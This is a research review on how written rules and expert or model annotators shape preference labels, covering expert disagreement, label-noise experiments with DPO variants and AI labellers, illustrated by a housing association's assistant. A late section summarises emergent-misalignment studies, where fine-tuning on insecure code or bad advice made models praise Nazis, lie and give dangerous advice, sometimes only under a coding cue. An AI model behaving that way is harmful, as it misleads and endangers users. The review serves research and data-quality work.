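The housing officers can settle conflicts between their own rules, but they don't have time to label thousands of answers. The usual remedy is to hire experts, such as housing solicitors or experienced tenancy advisers, instead of general annotators. Experts know the subject but still disagree with each other, and how a client should respond depends on why they disagree. The studies below cover the link from instructions to labels. In most of them, experts graded AI answers for research or for a benchmark (a standard test of AI models), so they applied their own standards or the researchers' rather than a client's.

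### How closely experts agree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI models on realistic work from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each one. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two professionals agreed 71% of the time, with a tie against a win counting as half an agreement. People choosing at random would score at least 50% on this measure, so 71% is modest for such careful work. When other experts reviewed cases that GPT-5 had lost to a human, they rated the model's work better 23% of the time.

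Physicians agree with each other about as well. In HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, they judged whether an answer to a health question met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the original paper put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. Its own analysis covers 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The resulting 77.5% agreement is above the original range, but the physicians considered the criterion met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is just under 0.4.

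Agreement in law varies widely, as four benchmarks show: *GreekBarBench* (2025), *AIReg-Bench* (2025), *LEXam* (2025) and *JUDGEBERT* (2025).

| What the raters judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to Greek bar exam questions (*GreekBarBench*) | 2 licensed lawyers | alpha 0.74 |
| Whether technical documents comply with the EU's AI Act (*AIReg-Bench*) | 6 lawyers, law graduates or law students, 3 per document | alpha 0.65 |
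| Answers to law exams, scored from 0 to 10 (*LEXam*) | 3 legal experts | kappa 0.49 |
| Whether a simplified text keeps its legal meaning (*JUDGEBERT*) | 5 annotators | alpha 0.10 |

The experts in *LEXam* ranked the answers similarly, with a correlation of 0.70, but their scores differed by nearly two points on average. Some experts were harsher than others, which matters less if a client only wants to know which of two answers is better. GDPval's 71% agreement figure pools finance with eight other sectors, so it doesn't show how closely financial professionals agree.

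Experts agree much more when someone has already broken the judgement into specific criteria. In *MKA* (2026), a November benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, experts gave pass-or-fail verdicts on individual criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time by GDPval's measure. That figure measures how consistently they applied the criteria, not whether the criteria were right.

### What experts notice that other people miss

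If experts agree only moderately, a client may wonder whether they are worth the extra money. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared expert and lay raters on emotional support. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, then measured three behaviours in the answers: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's account of what happened or who was to blame. Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 of the answers, and each answer also received about three ratings from US adults recruited online. The kappas in this table give partial credit for near misses.

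| Behaviour | One expert against the other (95% interval) | Average lay rating against average expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 (0.58–0.90) | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 (0.39–0.85) | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 (0.04–0.64) | 0.41 |

On endorsing, lay people seem to match the experts as well as the experts match each other. The two columns are hard to compare, though, because the second uses averages, in which individual errors partly cancel out, and the first uses single raters. The interval around 0.40 is also very wide.

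In the same study, a majority of lay raters spotted only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. Answers written in the style of a friend endorsed the user's account more often than answers in the style of a therapist, yet lay people found the two about equally helpful. If the housing association's assistant tells an angry tenant that her neighbour is plainly in the wrong, she may well like the answer, and so may a general annotator, so the association would need an expert to flag it. But the two experts agreed less about endorsement than about any other behaviour, so one expert's label would not be strong evidence.

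### Four reasons why experts disagree

Disagreement can come from missing facts, vague criteria, different schools of practice or plain error. Each needs a different response from the client.

| Cause | Housing example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Two solicitors assume different types of tenancy | More context in the item |
| Vague criteria | The guidelines require "the deadline" but not the way to appeal before it | Better guidelines |
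| Different schools of practice | One adviser puts legal rights first, another a quick settlement | A choice by the client |
| Error | A solicitor misreads a date | Quality control |

This overlaps with the reasons for wrong labels that Harvey and colleagues identified. The main addition is that experts belong to different schools of practice, so a label can be right by the standards of a respectable part of the profession and still be wrong for the client.

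A separate panel of physicians had marked the kind of uncertainty present in some HealthBench questions, and Borgohain and Mariathas used these marks to compare disagreement rates. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself and 13.2% where there was none. So physicians seem able to agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question, but have more trouble when they must guess the patient's circumstances.

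That is encouraging for clients, because a missing fact is usually easy to add. But the panel's marks explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular combination of question, answer and criterion, and none of the features tested could explain it.

The clearest example of experts disagreeing over vague criteria comes from Thailand. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained bar examiners and 26 AI models graded the same 15 exam answers. Where the grading rules prescribed how to score an answer, all 29 graders agreed well, with an alpha of 0.75. Where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner's judgement, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings, and nearly all the models' grades matched the majority reading. With only three examiners, replacing one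 could have reversed the majority.

Medical graders face similar gaps. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared two groups of physicians. Their disagreements often involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as a follow-up plan or when to seek emergency care. A guideline could state whether implicit advice counts.

Dividing an answer into smaller parts can also help experts agree. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts agreed 11% more on an answer's correctness when they graded it point by point than when they gave it one overall score. This removes disagreement over where one point ends and the next begins, but not disagreement about the law.

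Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. They repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, found something similar when they asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. They do not report the number of scores, but it may have been as low as eight, since all their percentages are multiples of 12.5%. Some experts may also have sincerely changed their minds.

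Unless experts judge some items more than once, researchers can't tell whether an expert is inconsistent or follows a different school of practice. This limits both the HealthBench analysis, in which no physician judged the same case twice, and the best study of schools of practice.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and practising together. They then independently scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and how clearly the response set out the limits of an AI. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist.

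The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. The ICCs for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Disagreement was greatest for hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where scores lay about 0.60 points from the three psychiatrists' average, and smallest for ADHD, at 0.46.

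The interviews suggest that the experts disagreed because they had different priorities. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and generally passed responses that avoided active harm. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI cannot see, and therefore wanted it to state its limits.

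The scores for setting out an AI's limits show these differences most clearly. Expert C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few did, so C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4.

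The low ICCs probably exaggerate the problem for preference pairs. The ICC is lower when one rater is harsher than another, but harshness doesn't matter when each rater only picks the better of two responses. Harshness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though. The correlation between scores for empathy and for setting out limits was 0.90 for Expert B but only 0.40 for Expert A, so the two evidently had different ideas of how these qualities relate.

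Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. They argue that longer calibration might only have produced conformity, and that consensus would have required someone to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and Jafari and colleagues also question whether there was a correct answer to find.

This is a good argument against treating a panel's compromise as the truth about psychiatry. It is less of an obstacle for a client, which needs the psychiatrists only to apply its rule, even if they disagree with it. A mental-health charity could decide that every response must mention that it comes from an AI, and Expert A could label by that rule while considering it unnecessary. The researchers did not try adding such a rule to the scales, which would have shown how much of the disagreement came from vague wording.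 They do suggest that a service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, could give more weight to experts whose philosophy fits it.

### Averaging two schools of practice

Averaging scores, the usual way to handle disagreement, can favour an answer that no expert would choose. Suppose a tenant is two months behind with the rent and asks the housing association's assistant what to do. One adviser believes tenants should never agree to anything before getting independent legal advice. The other believes delay is the greatest danger, so tenants should phone the arrears team at once. They score three answers from 1 to 5.

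| Answer | Adviser who puts legal rights first | Adviser who puts quick settlement first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Get legal advice before you agree to anything" | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| "Phone the arrears team today and agree a plan" | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| "You could do either", with no recommendation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The third answer has the highest average score because each adviser gives it credit for mentioning the step they prefer. A model trained on the averages will learn to recommend nothing, though both advisers think the tenant needs a recommendation. She may do nothing for another month, as the second adviser feared, and then sign whatever plan the association offers, as the first feared.

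Preference pairs lead to a different problem. If each school supplies half of the labels, the first two answers each win half of their comparisons, and the learned margin between them is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. A model that was equally likely to give either answer before training will remain so, and two tenants with the same arrears could receive opposite advice. The adviser's school is hidden context, and recording it would at least let the developer separate the two sets of labels.

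Sometimes a compromise is the best policy. The association might decide that a landlord's assistant should list the options and leave the choice to the tenant. In that case, its officers should make the decision and write it into the guidelines, so that the advisers can follow it when they label. Jafari and colleagues likewise describe averaging as a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes the system makes and who suffers from them.

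### The profession's view and the client's

Outside experts may all prefer an answer that the client's rules forbid. Solicitors normally discuss the chances of winning with a client who is considering a claim. If the housing association hired ten solicitors to compare answers about disputes, all ten might prefer an answer that estimates the tenant's chances, even though the association bans predictions.

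A vendor that recruits by qualifications and years of experience gets people who can represent their profession. The solicitors can check an appeal deadline, but they have no special knowledge of how this landlord wants to treat its tenants, and their training may favor a different approach. For rules about treating tenants, the association should compare the solicitors' labels with those of its officers, as it would for any other annotator. The same applies to acceptance cases that outside experts write.

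Lin and colleagues tested how well experts can convey their standards by writing them down. Nine experts from language technology research and the IT industry had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and market size. The researchers then asked each expert to describe their background and criteria, and to explain their scores for some examples. They used different parts of this information to adapt a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores.

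One of the methods, model editing, makes targeted changes to a model's weights. With only the expert's background as extra information, the edited model predicted between 20% and 39% of scores exactly. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts, better for one and no different for another. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 32% to 18%. Adding the explanations as well did not solve the problem.

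One possible reason is that experts cannot fully describe how they judge. Another is that they filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so some criteria may be rationalisations. The model was also a small one from 2024, and a current one might use written criteria much better. Still, the result is a reason for the association to collect labelled examples from its officers along with their written rules. Fine-tuning on an expert's own scores often worked better than editing, and it raised accuracy from 9% to 46% for the expert who gained most.

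### Labelling first and discussing afterwards

Many research projects resolve disagreements among their experts in stages. The experts label the same items independently, discuss where their labels differ, revise the guidelines and start again with new items. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, in which two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates spent six months sorting what tutors say to pupils into 29 types of teaching move. When they couldn't agree on an item, they set it aside until the guidelines had improved. The paper also mentions a project in which, every week for three months, three experts labelled about 500 paragraphs of Chinese government policy and then compared notes.

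Labeling independently first matters because a discussion can hide disagreement. If the senior adviser speaks first, the junior one may go along with her. Separate labels record both views, and the advisers can then discuss which of the four causes applies. If one adviser assumed a different type of tenancy, the item should specify the type. If they both understand the facts and the rule and still disagree, they probably belong to different schools and should ask the client.

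Someone also has to decide the cases that discussion can't settle. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), one of the authors, who had legal training, resolved every disagreement. This makes sense for a research project, because the authors defined what to measure. In a client's project, the equivalent person is a housing officer, not the consultancy's project manager.

### Sending experts to the cases where models disagree

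Months of weekly meetings are too expensive for most clients. He and colleagues looked for a shortcut, in an experiment from September 2026. They took the teachers' first version of the guidelines and had six models from different companies use it to label 6,595 utterances by tutors. They then measured how far the models disagreed about each one:

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models, p is the share of models that assigned a particular label, and the sum runs over all the labels assigned. D is 0 when all the models assign the same label and 1 when each assigns a different one. Suppose six models label "complaints like yours usually fail" as either a prediction or not a prediction, and they split three to three. Then D = 1 / log₂ 6 = 0.39, the highest possible value for six models and two labels.

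The researchers used the disputed cases to improve the guidelines in three ways. In the first, a model proposed revisions and the teachers edited them. In the second, a model wrote questions about the disputed distinctions and the teachers answered them. In the third, the teachers labelled 120 disputed utterances without seeing the models' labels and gave their reasons. In the last two, a model revised the guidelines based on what the teachers wrote. To test each version, the researchers had the six models use it to label 4,032 other utterances and compared the results with labels the teachers had already agreed on.

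| Guidelines | Time per teacher | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Teachers edited a model's revisions (best variant) | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Teachers answered a model's questions (best variant) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Teachers labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Teachers' own final version | About 300 hours, for the whole project | 57.8% |

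A model working alone achieved nothing, presumably because it could identify a disputed distinction but not predict which side the teachers would take. Asking experts to approve a model's text hardly helped either. This matters for clients because a consultancy may well ask the housing officers only to review draft guidelines. Their review might expose an obvious mistake such as the 80-word limit, but labelling difficult cases seems to reveal much more of what experts know.

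The comparison between three hours and 300 overstates the shortcut's advantage. By the time of the experiment, the two teachers had spent six months on the project and had produced the test labels. Much of what they wrote down in those three hours probably came from the previous 300. They also did the three exercises in the same order, with the most successful one last. That exercise changed the guidelines for 24 labels, while the best question-answering variant could change 25 and some others only 12. The test measured how well models could follow the guidelines, and the teachers' own version might have worked better for human annotators.

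Like the teachers, the housing officers have applied their rules for years. Two of them could each label 60 disputed answers in an afternoon. But the method finds only the cases on which models differ. If all six models accept "complaints like yours usually fail", D is 0 and the officers never see the answer. The Thai study suggests that this is a real danger, since nearly all of its 26 models followed one reading where the human examiners had two. The association should also give its officers some randomly chosen answers, including ones on which every model agrees.

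## Experiments that change the instructions, the labels or the labeller

The association can estimate how many labels are wrong by checking a random sample of answers, but not how much the errors will affect the trained model. To measure that effect, researchers change one step of the process and keep the rest the same. Most of these experiments test the step from labels to trained model, using public data and small open models, and none starts from a real client's rules.

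### Errors that fall at random

Researchers usually take labels they treat as correct, reverse some of them and train a model on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this with T5-Large, a small model even for 2024, on summarising Reddit posts and continuing conversations. They used a larger reward model to supply the correct preference for each pair of answers and, after DPO training, to measure how often the new answers beat those from before training.

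When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still won more than half of its comparisons, but at 50%, where the labels are random, training made the model worse. This fits the theory that random errors weaken a preference without reversing it.

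Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of labelling error. In the first, every label was equally likely to be wrong. In the second, mistakes were more likely when the two responses were close in quality. In the third, the labeller worked from slightly inaccurate scores. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, which suggested that the harm depended on the amount of noise rather than its type. But none of them favoured a particular kind of response, so this conclusion doesn't extend to misread guidelines.

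More data can compensate for random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), results followed the same kind of curve when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong as when all were right, though a little less closely. The paper's theory predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the curve appears, so a housing association with a few thousand labels probably can't rely on the amount of data to make up for errors.

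Random errors can also hurt a model's performance at ordinary rates. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, reversed 20% of the labels used to train Mistral-7B with SimPO, a relative of DPO. The model's win rate on a standard test fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. A 20% error rate is realistic, since Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences were wrong.

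### Errors that follow a pattern

The most useful experiment for a client compares random label errors with label errors that favour short answers, much as the 80-word limit would. Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, another small model, on Anthropic's data. They reversed labels at random in one set of runs, and in the other they used response length to choose which labels to reverse, so that shorter answers seemed better. They measured how often the trained model favoured the right response in test pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

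| Method and type of error | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO, favouring short answers | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO, random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr.DPO, favouring short answers | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO, random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
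| GAPO, favouring short answers | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

With ordinary DPO, a 10% rate of errors favouring short answers did more damage than a 40% rate of random errors. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because accuracy rose from 51.7% to 54.3% when the error rate doubled, so chance probably shifts the results by a few points either way. The model is also small, and DPO reached only 63.3% accuracy with clean labels. Still, the gap between the two kinds of error is large and appears with all three methods.

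Not every systematic error is this harmful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a systematic shift in ratings had little effect on reward models that learn from graded ratings instead of simple choices. Average accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original ratings. Random ratings did more harm, especially once they made up three-quarters of the data. A likely explanation is that a systematic shift usually leaves the better response with the higher rating, as when one annotator is harsher than another. The 80-word limit changes which response is preferred, so it belongs with the errors in the table.

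*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose condition pushes their choices slightly in one direction, for example from 50% to 53% in favour of a certain kind of answer. It argues, but does not test, that once a reward model has learned the shift, later training can make it more visible in the language model's answers.

### Training methods that allow for errors

Developers have proposed many versions of DPO that tolerate wrong labels. *PORT* (2026) sorts them into three groups. Smoothing methods such as cDPO treat each label as probably right instead of certainly right. Filtering methods remove suspect pairs, and reweighting methods such as Dr.DPO keep them but give them less weight. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes PerpCorrect, which finds and corrects suspect labels by comparing how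 improbable the two responses are under a language model.

The mathematics of one method shows what they rely on. Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, replaces the ordinary loss with

L_robust = [(1 − ε) · L(y⁺, y⁻) − ε · L(y⁻, y⁺)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L(y⁺, y⁻) is the DPO loss for the label as recorded, L(y⁻, y⁺) is the loss with the label reversed, and ε is the share of labels the developer believes are wrong. If ε is 0.2, the formula gives the recorded label a weight of 4/3 and the reversed label a weight of −1/3.

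Let a be the loss for the correct label on some pair and b the loss for the wrong one. If annotators get such pairs right 80% of the time, the average loss is

0.8 × (4a/3 − b/3) + 0.2 × (4b/3 − a/3) = a

so the errors cancel exactly, and the model trains as if every label were correct. At ε = 0.5 the formula would divide by zero, because coin tosses contain nothing to recover.

Now suppose that 20% of the association's labels are wrong, but all the errors are on pairs where only one answer includes an appeal deadline. Annotators get these pairs wrong every time, so the loss for each is 4b/3 − a/3. Training lowers this loss by making the model prefer the answer without the deadline, so the model learns the wrong rule even though the developer entered the correct error rate.

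Dr.DPO failed in a similar way in the experiment above. It beat DPO at every rate of random error. But when 20% or more of the labels wrongly favoured short answers, it did worse than both DPO and guessing. Perhaps the model soon learned to favour short answers, so Dr.DPO treated correct labels favouring long ones as mistakes.

GAPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, held up better. For each batch of pairs, it makes a small change to the model that weakens the batch's preferences as much as possible. It then gives less weight to pairs whose preference collapses under this change. But it identifies errors only roughly. In a test with 20% random errors, 30.1% of labels were wrong in the fifth of pairs with the least weight, compared with 16.9% in the fifth with the most. GAPO also takes about twice as long per training step as SimPO. When errors favoured short answers at the 40% rate,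 it did no better than DPO.

A developer who suspects a particular pattern of wrong labels can model it directly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a method that learns how the chance of a wrong label depends on features of the data such as length. In its tests, DPO and SimPO declined most as errors increased, while cDPO, robust DPO and another error-tolerant method, ROPO, were moderately resilient. *PLC-DPO* (2026) addresses pairs in which reversing the label would not help because neither response is better.

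These methods give clients an inexpensive way to catch mistakes made by tired annotators. They find labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data or with the model's predictions. If most annotators share a misreading, the resulting labels are consistent with both, so the methods are likely to miss it.

### Giving annotators more to work from

Few experiments follow a change in the instructions through to a trained model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They had the same human annotators check three similar sets of preference pairs, with different support for each set, and trained a reward model on each checked set.

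| What annotators had | Average benchmark score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task, the qualities users want and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also a full checking procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 may be chance. The gain of 3.2 points in the last row is too large to be chance, but it followed both a stricter procedure and better tools, and Liu and colleagues did not measure their effects separately. A language model wrote the guideline for each pair, so this is evidence that specific instructions help, but not that they conveyed any client's wishes.

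In the same project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs from public sources did not produce a better reward model than the small starting set had. But about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

None of the experiments in this section shortened a client's guidelines, gave annotators both versions and compared the resulting models. The annotation company that shortened its clients' 140 pages of guidelines could have run such a test on a few hundred items.

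### Five models under one specification

Another way to test instructions is to look for cases they do not settle. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. They had AI models write over 410,000 requests that each put two values in conflict. One asked for a short paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing would definitely halve its IT costs.

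Twelve models answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured either value. The researchers measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. For five OpenAI models, they also had three AI judges from different companies read the Model Spec and decide whether each answer complied. An answer failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| | Randomly chosen requests | Requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed |
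|---|---|---|
| All five models comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. When Zhang and colleagues read the examples, they found rules that contradicted each other. The Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid giving out dangerous information, so a model could not answer or refuse some research questions without breaking a rule. The association's rules on full detail and predictions conflict in a similar way.

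Other answers all complied but differed greatly. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The association's ban would allow both "I can't predict the outcome" and "I can't predict the outcome, but here is how to complain", but its officers would surely prefer the second.

The judges often disagreed too. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict in 68–77% of cases, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. One judge accepted a general explanation of how banks assess loans as educational, while another called it financial advice that needed a disclaimer. An AI judge that checks a client's finished model may well be applying its own reading of an unclear rule.

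Nobody rewrote the Model Spec and retrained the models, so this study is not a strict experiment. The five models also differ in size and training, which would produce some disagreement whatever the specification said. Because the requests were designed to cause conflict, the failure rates don't describe ordinary use. The study is still good evidence that a long, carefully written specification leaves many decisions open.

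### When a model does the labelling

Replacing human annotators with models makes labels much more consistent. In Jin, Shen and colleagues' (2025) *TaP*, three PhD students and six models compared responses to 300 Chinese prompts.

| Who is compared | How often they agree |
|---|---|
| Two students | 77–80% |
| Two models | 90–96% |
| A student and a model | 74–90% |

The models agreed with each other more than the students did, but some models matched a student only about three-quarters of the time. The table can't show who was right. One student agreed more with every model than with either other student, so the models may have been closer to a common view of quality. But nobody had a client's rules to apply, and the three students were all computer science researchers, which is a narrow group.

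Suppose five models label 1,000 pairs for the association. In 100 of them, the answer the officers would reject contains a phrase such as "complaints like yours usually fail", but every model prefers that answer because it is short. On the other 900, each model makes independent mistakes 3% of the time. Any two models then agree on about 95% of the 1,000 pairs, but each matches the officers on only 87%. A majority vote among the five removes nearly all the independent mistakes and raises agreement with the officers to 90%. Adding more models won't raise it further, because they all get the same 100 pairs wrong.

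Models share such mistakes partly because they already associate a meaning with a word. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models classify online comments as toxic or not, using five datasets that define toxicity differently. The models first received only the name of the task, then more help, such as the dataset's own definition or labelled examples.

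The definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all the forms of help, the models corrected 34.8% of their original mistakes. They corrected only 21% of the mistakes they had made with more than 90% confidence. Human labels served as the correct answers, so some of these mistakes may be labelling errors in the datasets. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow definitions better.

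The researchers also gave the models definitions borrowed from other datasets. Narrow definitions made the models label fewer comments as toxic, and broad ones usually made them label more. But average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, whether the definition was right or wrong. A consultancy that gives a model the wrong definition of a prediction will not be able to tell from the model's confidence scores.

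In Casanova and colleagues' study, the best and worst definitions differed by about six points in accuracy when averaged over all five datasets, as did the best and worst models, so a client should test both definitions and models. They conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model, but they overstate the difference by comparing a 17-point range from one dataset with an average range of 5 points.

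They also propose a check that needs no labelled data. Before showing a model the definition, the researcher asks it to explain the concept and measures how similar the explanation is to the definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to be more accurate on the same task, with a moderate correlation of 0.41. The association could ask several models what counts as predicting the outcome of a dispute. A model that mentions only explicit statements such as "you will win" is probably a poor annotator for that rule.

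When the guidelines don't cover a case, a model falls back on its own defaults. In the stress tests, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and Gemini models tended to prioritise emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. A vendor that switches labelling models to save money could therefore change how the association's assistant talks to tenants, even if the guidelines stay the same.

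Human guidance makes models better annotators. When Liu and colleagues compared ways of checking preference data, models working alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points. Showing the models similar pairs that people had already labelled gained 0.9 points over showing them none. Checking by people brought the largest single gain, 2.3 points. People could not have checked all 26 million pairs in the final dataset, so they labelled a small part carefully and models used those labels to judge the rest. A client could do the same with its officers' labels.

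Some research favours models' labels over human ones. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), labels based on model scores matched human choices about 68% of the time, and where the two differed, training on the model-based labels gave better results. This is a reasonable argument for using models' labels to train a generally capable assistant. It is much weaker for a client whose rules differ from general ideas of quality, as a landlord's ban on predictions does.

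### When wrong answers change other behaviour

A misread rule may damage more than the behaviour it concerns. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. One explanation from later research is that the training strengthens a harmful character the model had already learned from its pretraining data.

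Several teams have since varied the amount of bad data. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, mixed correct answers with wrong ones in coding, finance, health and law. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, diluted insecure code with ordinary conversations, and poisonous recipes with safe ones. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for changes inside the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained on smaller and smaller subsets of 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, without adding good data.

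| Study | Amount of bad data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 10–90% of the mix | Clear harm to moral behaviour only above 75%, and none from code |
| Dubiński and colleagues, code | 5–100% of the mix | Up to 90%, at most about 2% of answers misaligned on standard questions; with a coding cue, 22–31% at a 20% share |
| Dubiński and colleagues, recipes | 10%, 20% and 30% of the mix | None on standard questions; at 20%, up to 9% on questions about the sea or fishing |
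| *Persona Features* | From 5% of the mix | An internal "toxic persona" feature becomes more active |
| Paulo and colleagues | 1%, 5% and more of the set, with no good data | 5%, about 295 examples, does as much harm as the full set; 1% does little |

The cue in the second row was an instruction to write the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure examples. Without the cue, the same models looked safe on standard questions. Further training on 10,000 good examples did not fully remove the problem, since prompts with code-related cues still brought out the bad behaviour.

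Ouyang and colleagues' summary describes a dramatic loss of performance when 10–25% of the data is wrong, but their results section calls the effect insignificant. Their description of the curves fits the results section, with most of the damage coming when more than half of the data is wrong. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a data vendor, which has an interest in clients worrying about data quality.

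The bad examples in these experiments were deliberately harmful, unlike most vendor mistakes. Answers that are too short, or that say "complaints like yours usually fail", are unlikely to make a model adopt a malicious character. Paulo and colleagues found that an automatic safety classifier could almost perfectly separate good from bad advice in an even mix of the two, but it would probably not flag the association's forbidden predictions, which are polite and often true. All of these experiments trained models to imitate written answers, so they are weaker evidence about training on preference pairs.

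The subtly wrong advice that Ouyang and colleagues used is the closest match to a vendor's mistakes. When most of the data was wrong, subtle errors harmed moral behaviour more than obvious ones did in finance and law, though not in health. Annotators who don't know housing law could easily make similar errors, such as giving the wrong appeal deadline.

If one subcontractor wrote all the answers about rent arrears and got them wrong, the model might answer badly only when a tenant asks about arrears. The association would need to test the model on those questions, because the model's answers about repairs could still be good.

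## Case reports from laboratories and organisations that trained models on written rules

A few organisations have published accounts of whole projects, from the written rules to the finished model, whereas an experiment changes only one step. In most of these accounts, the organisation that held the rules also trained the model. The accounts therefore show how rules pass from the people who hold them to the people or programs that produce the data, but contain little about clients and outside developers.

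### OpenAI's summaries in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each text, annotators from the vendor Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. The researchers had given Scale short instructions and about 100 examples they had labelled themselves. Under these instructions, a good summary was useful, accurate and clear on its own, and a bad one included information not in the text.

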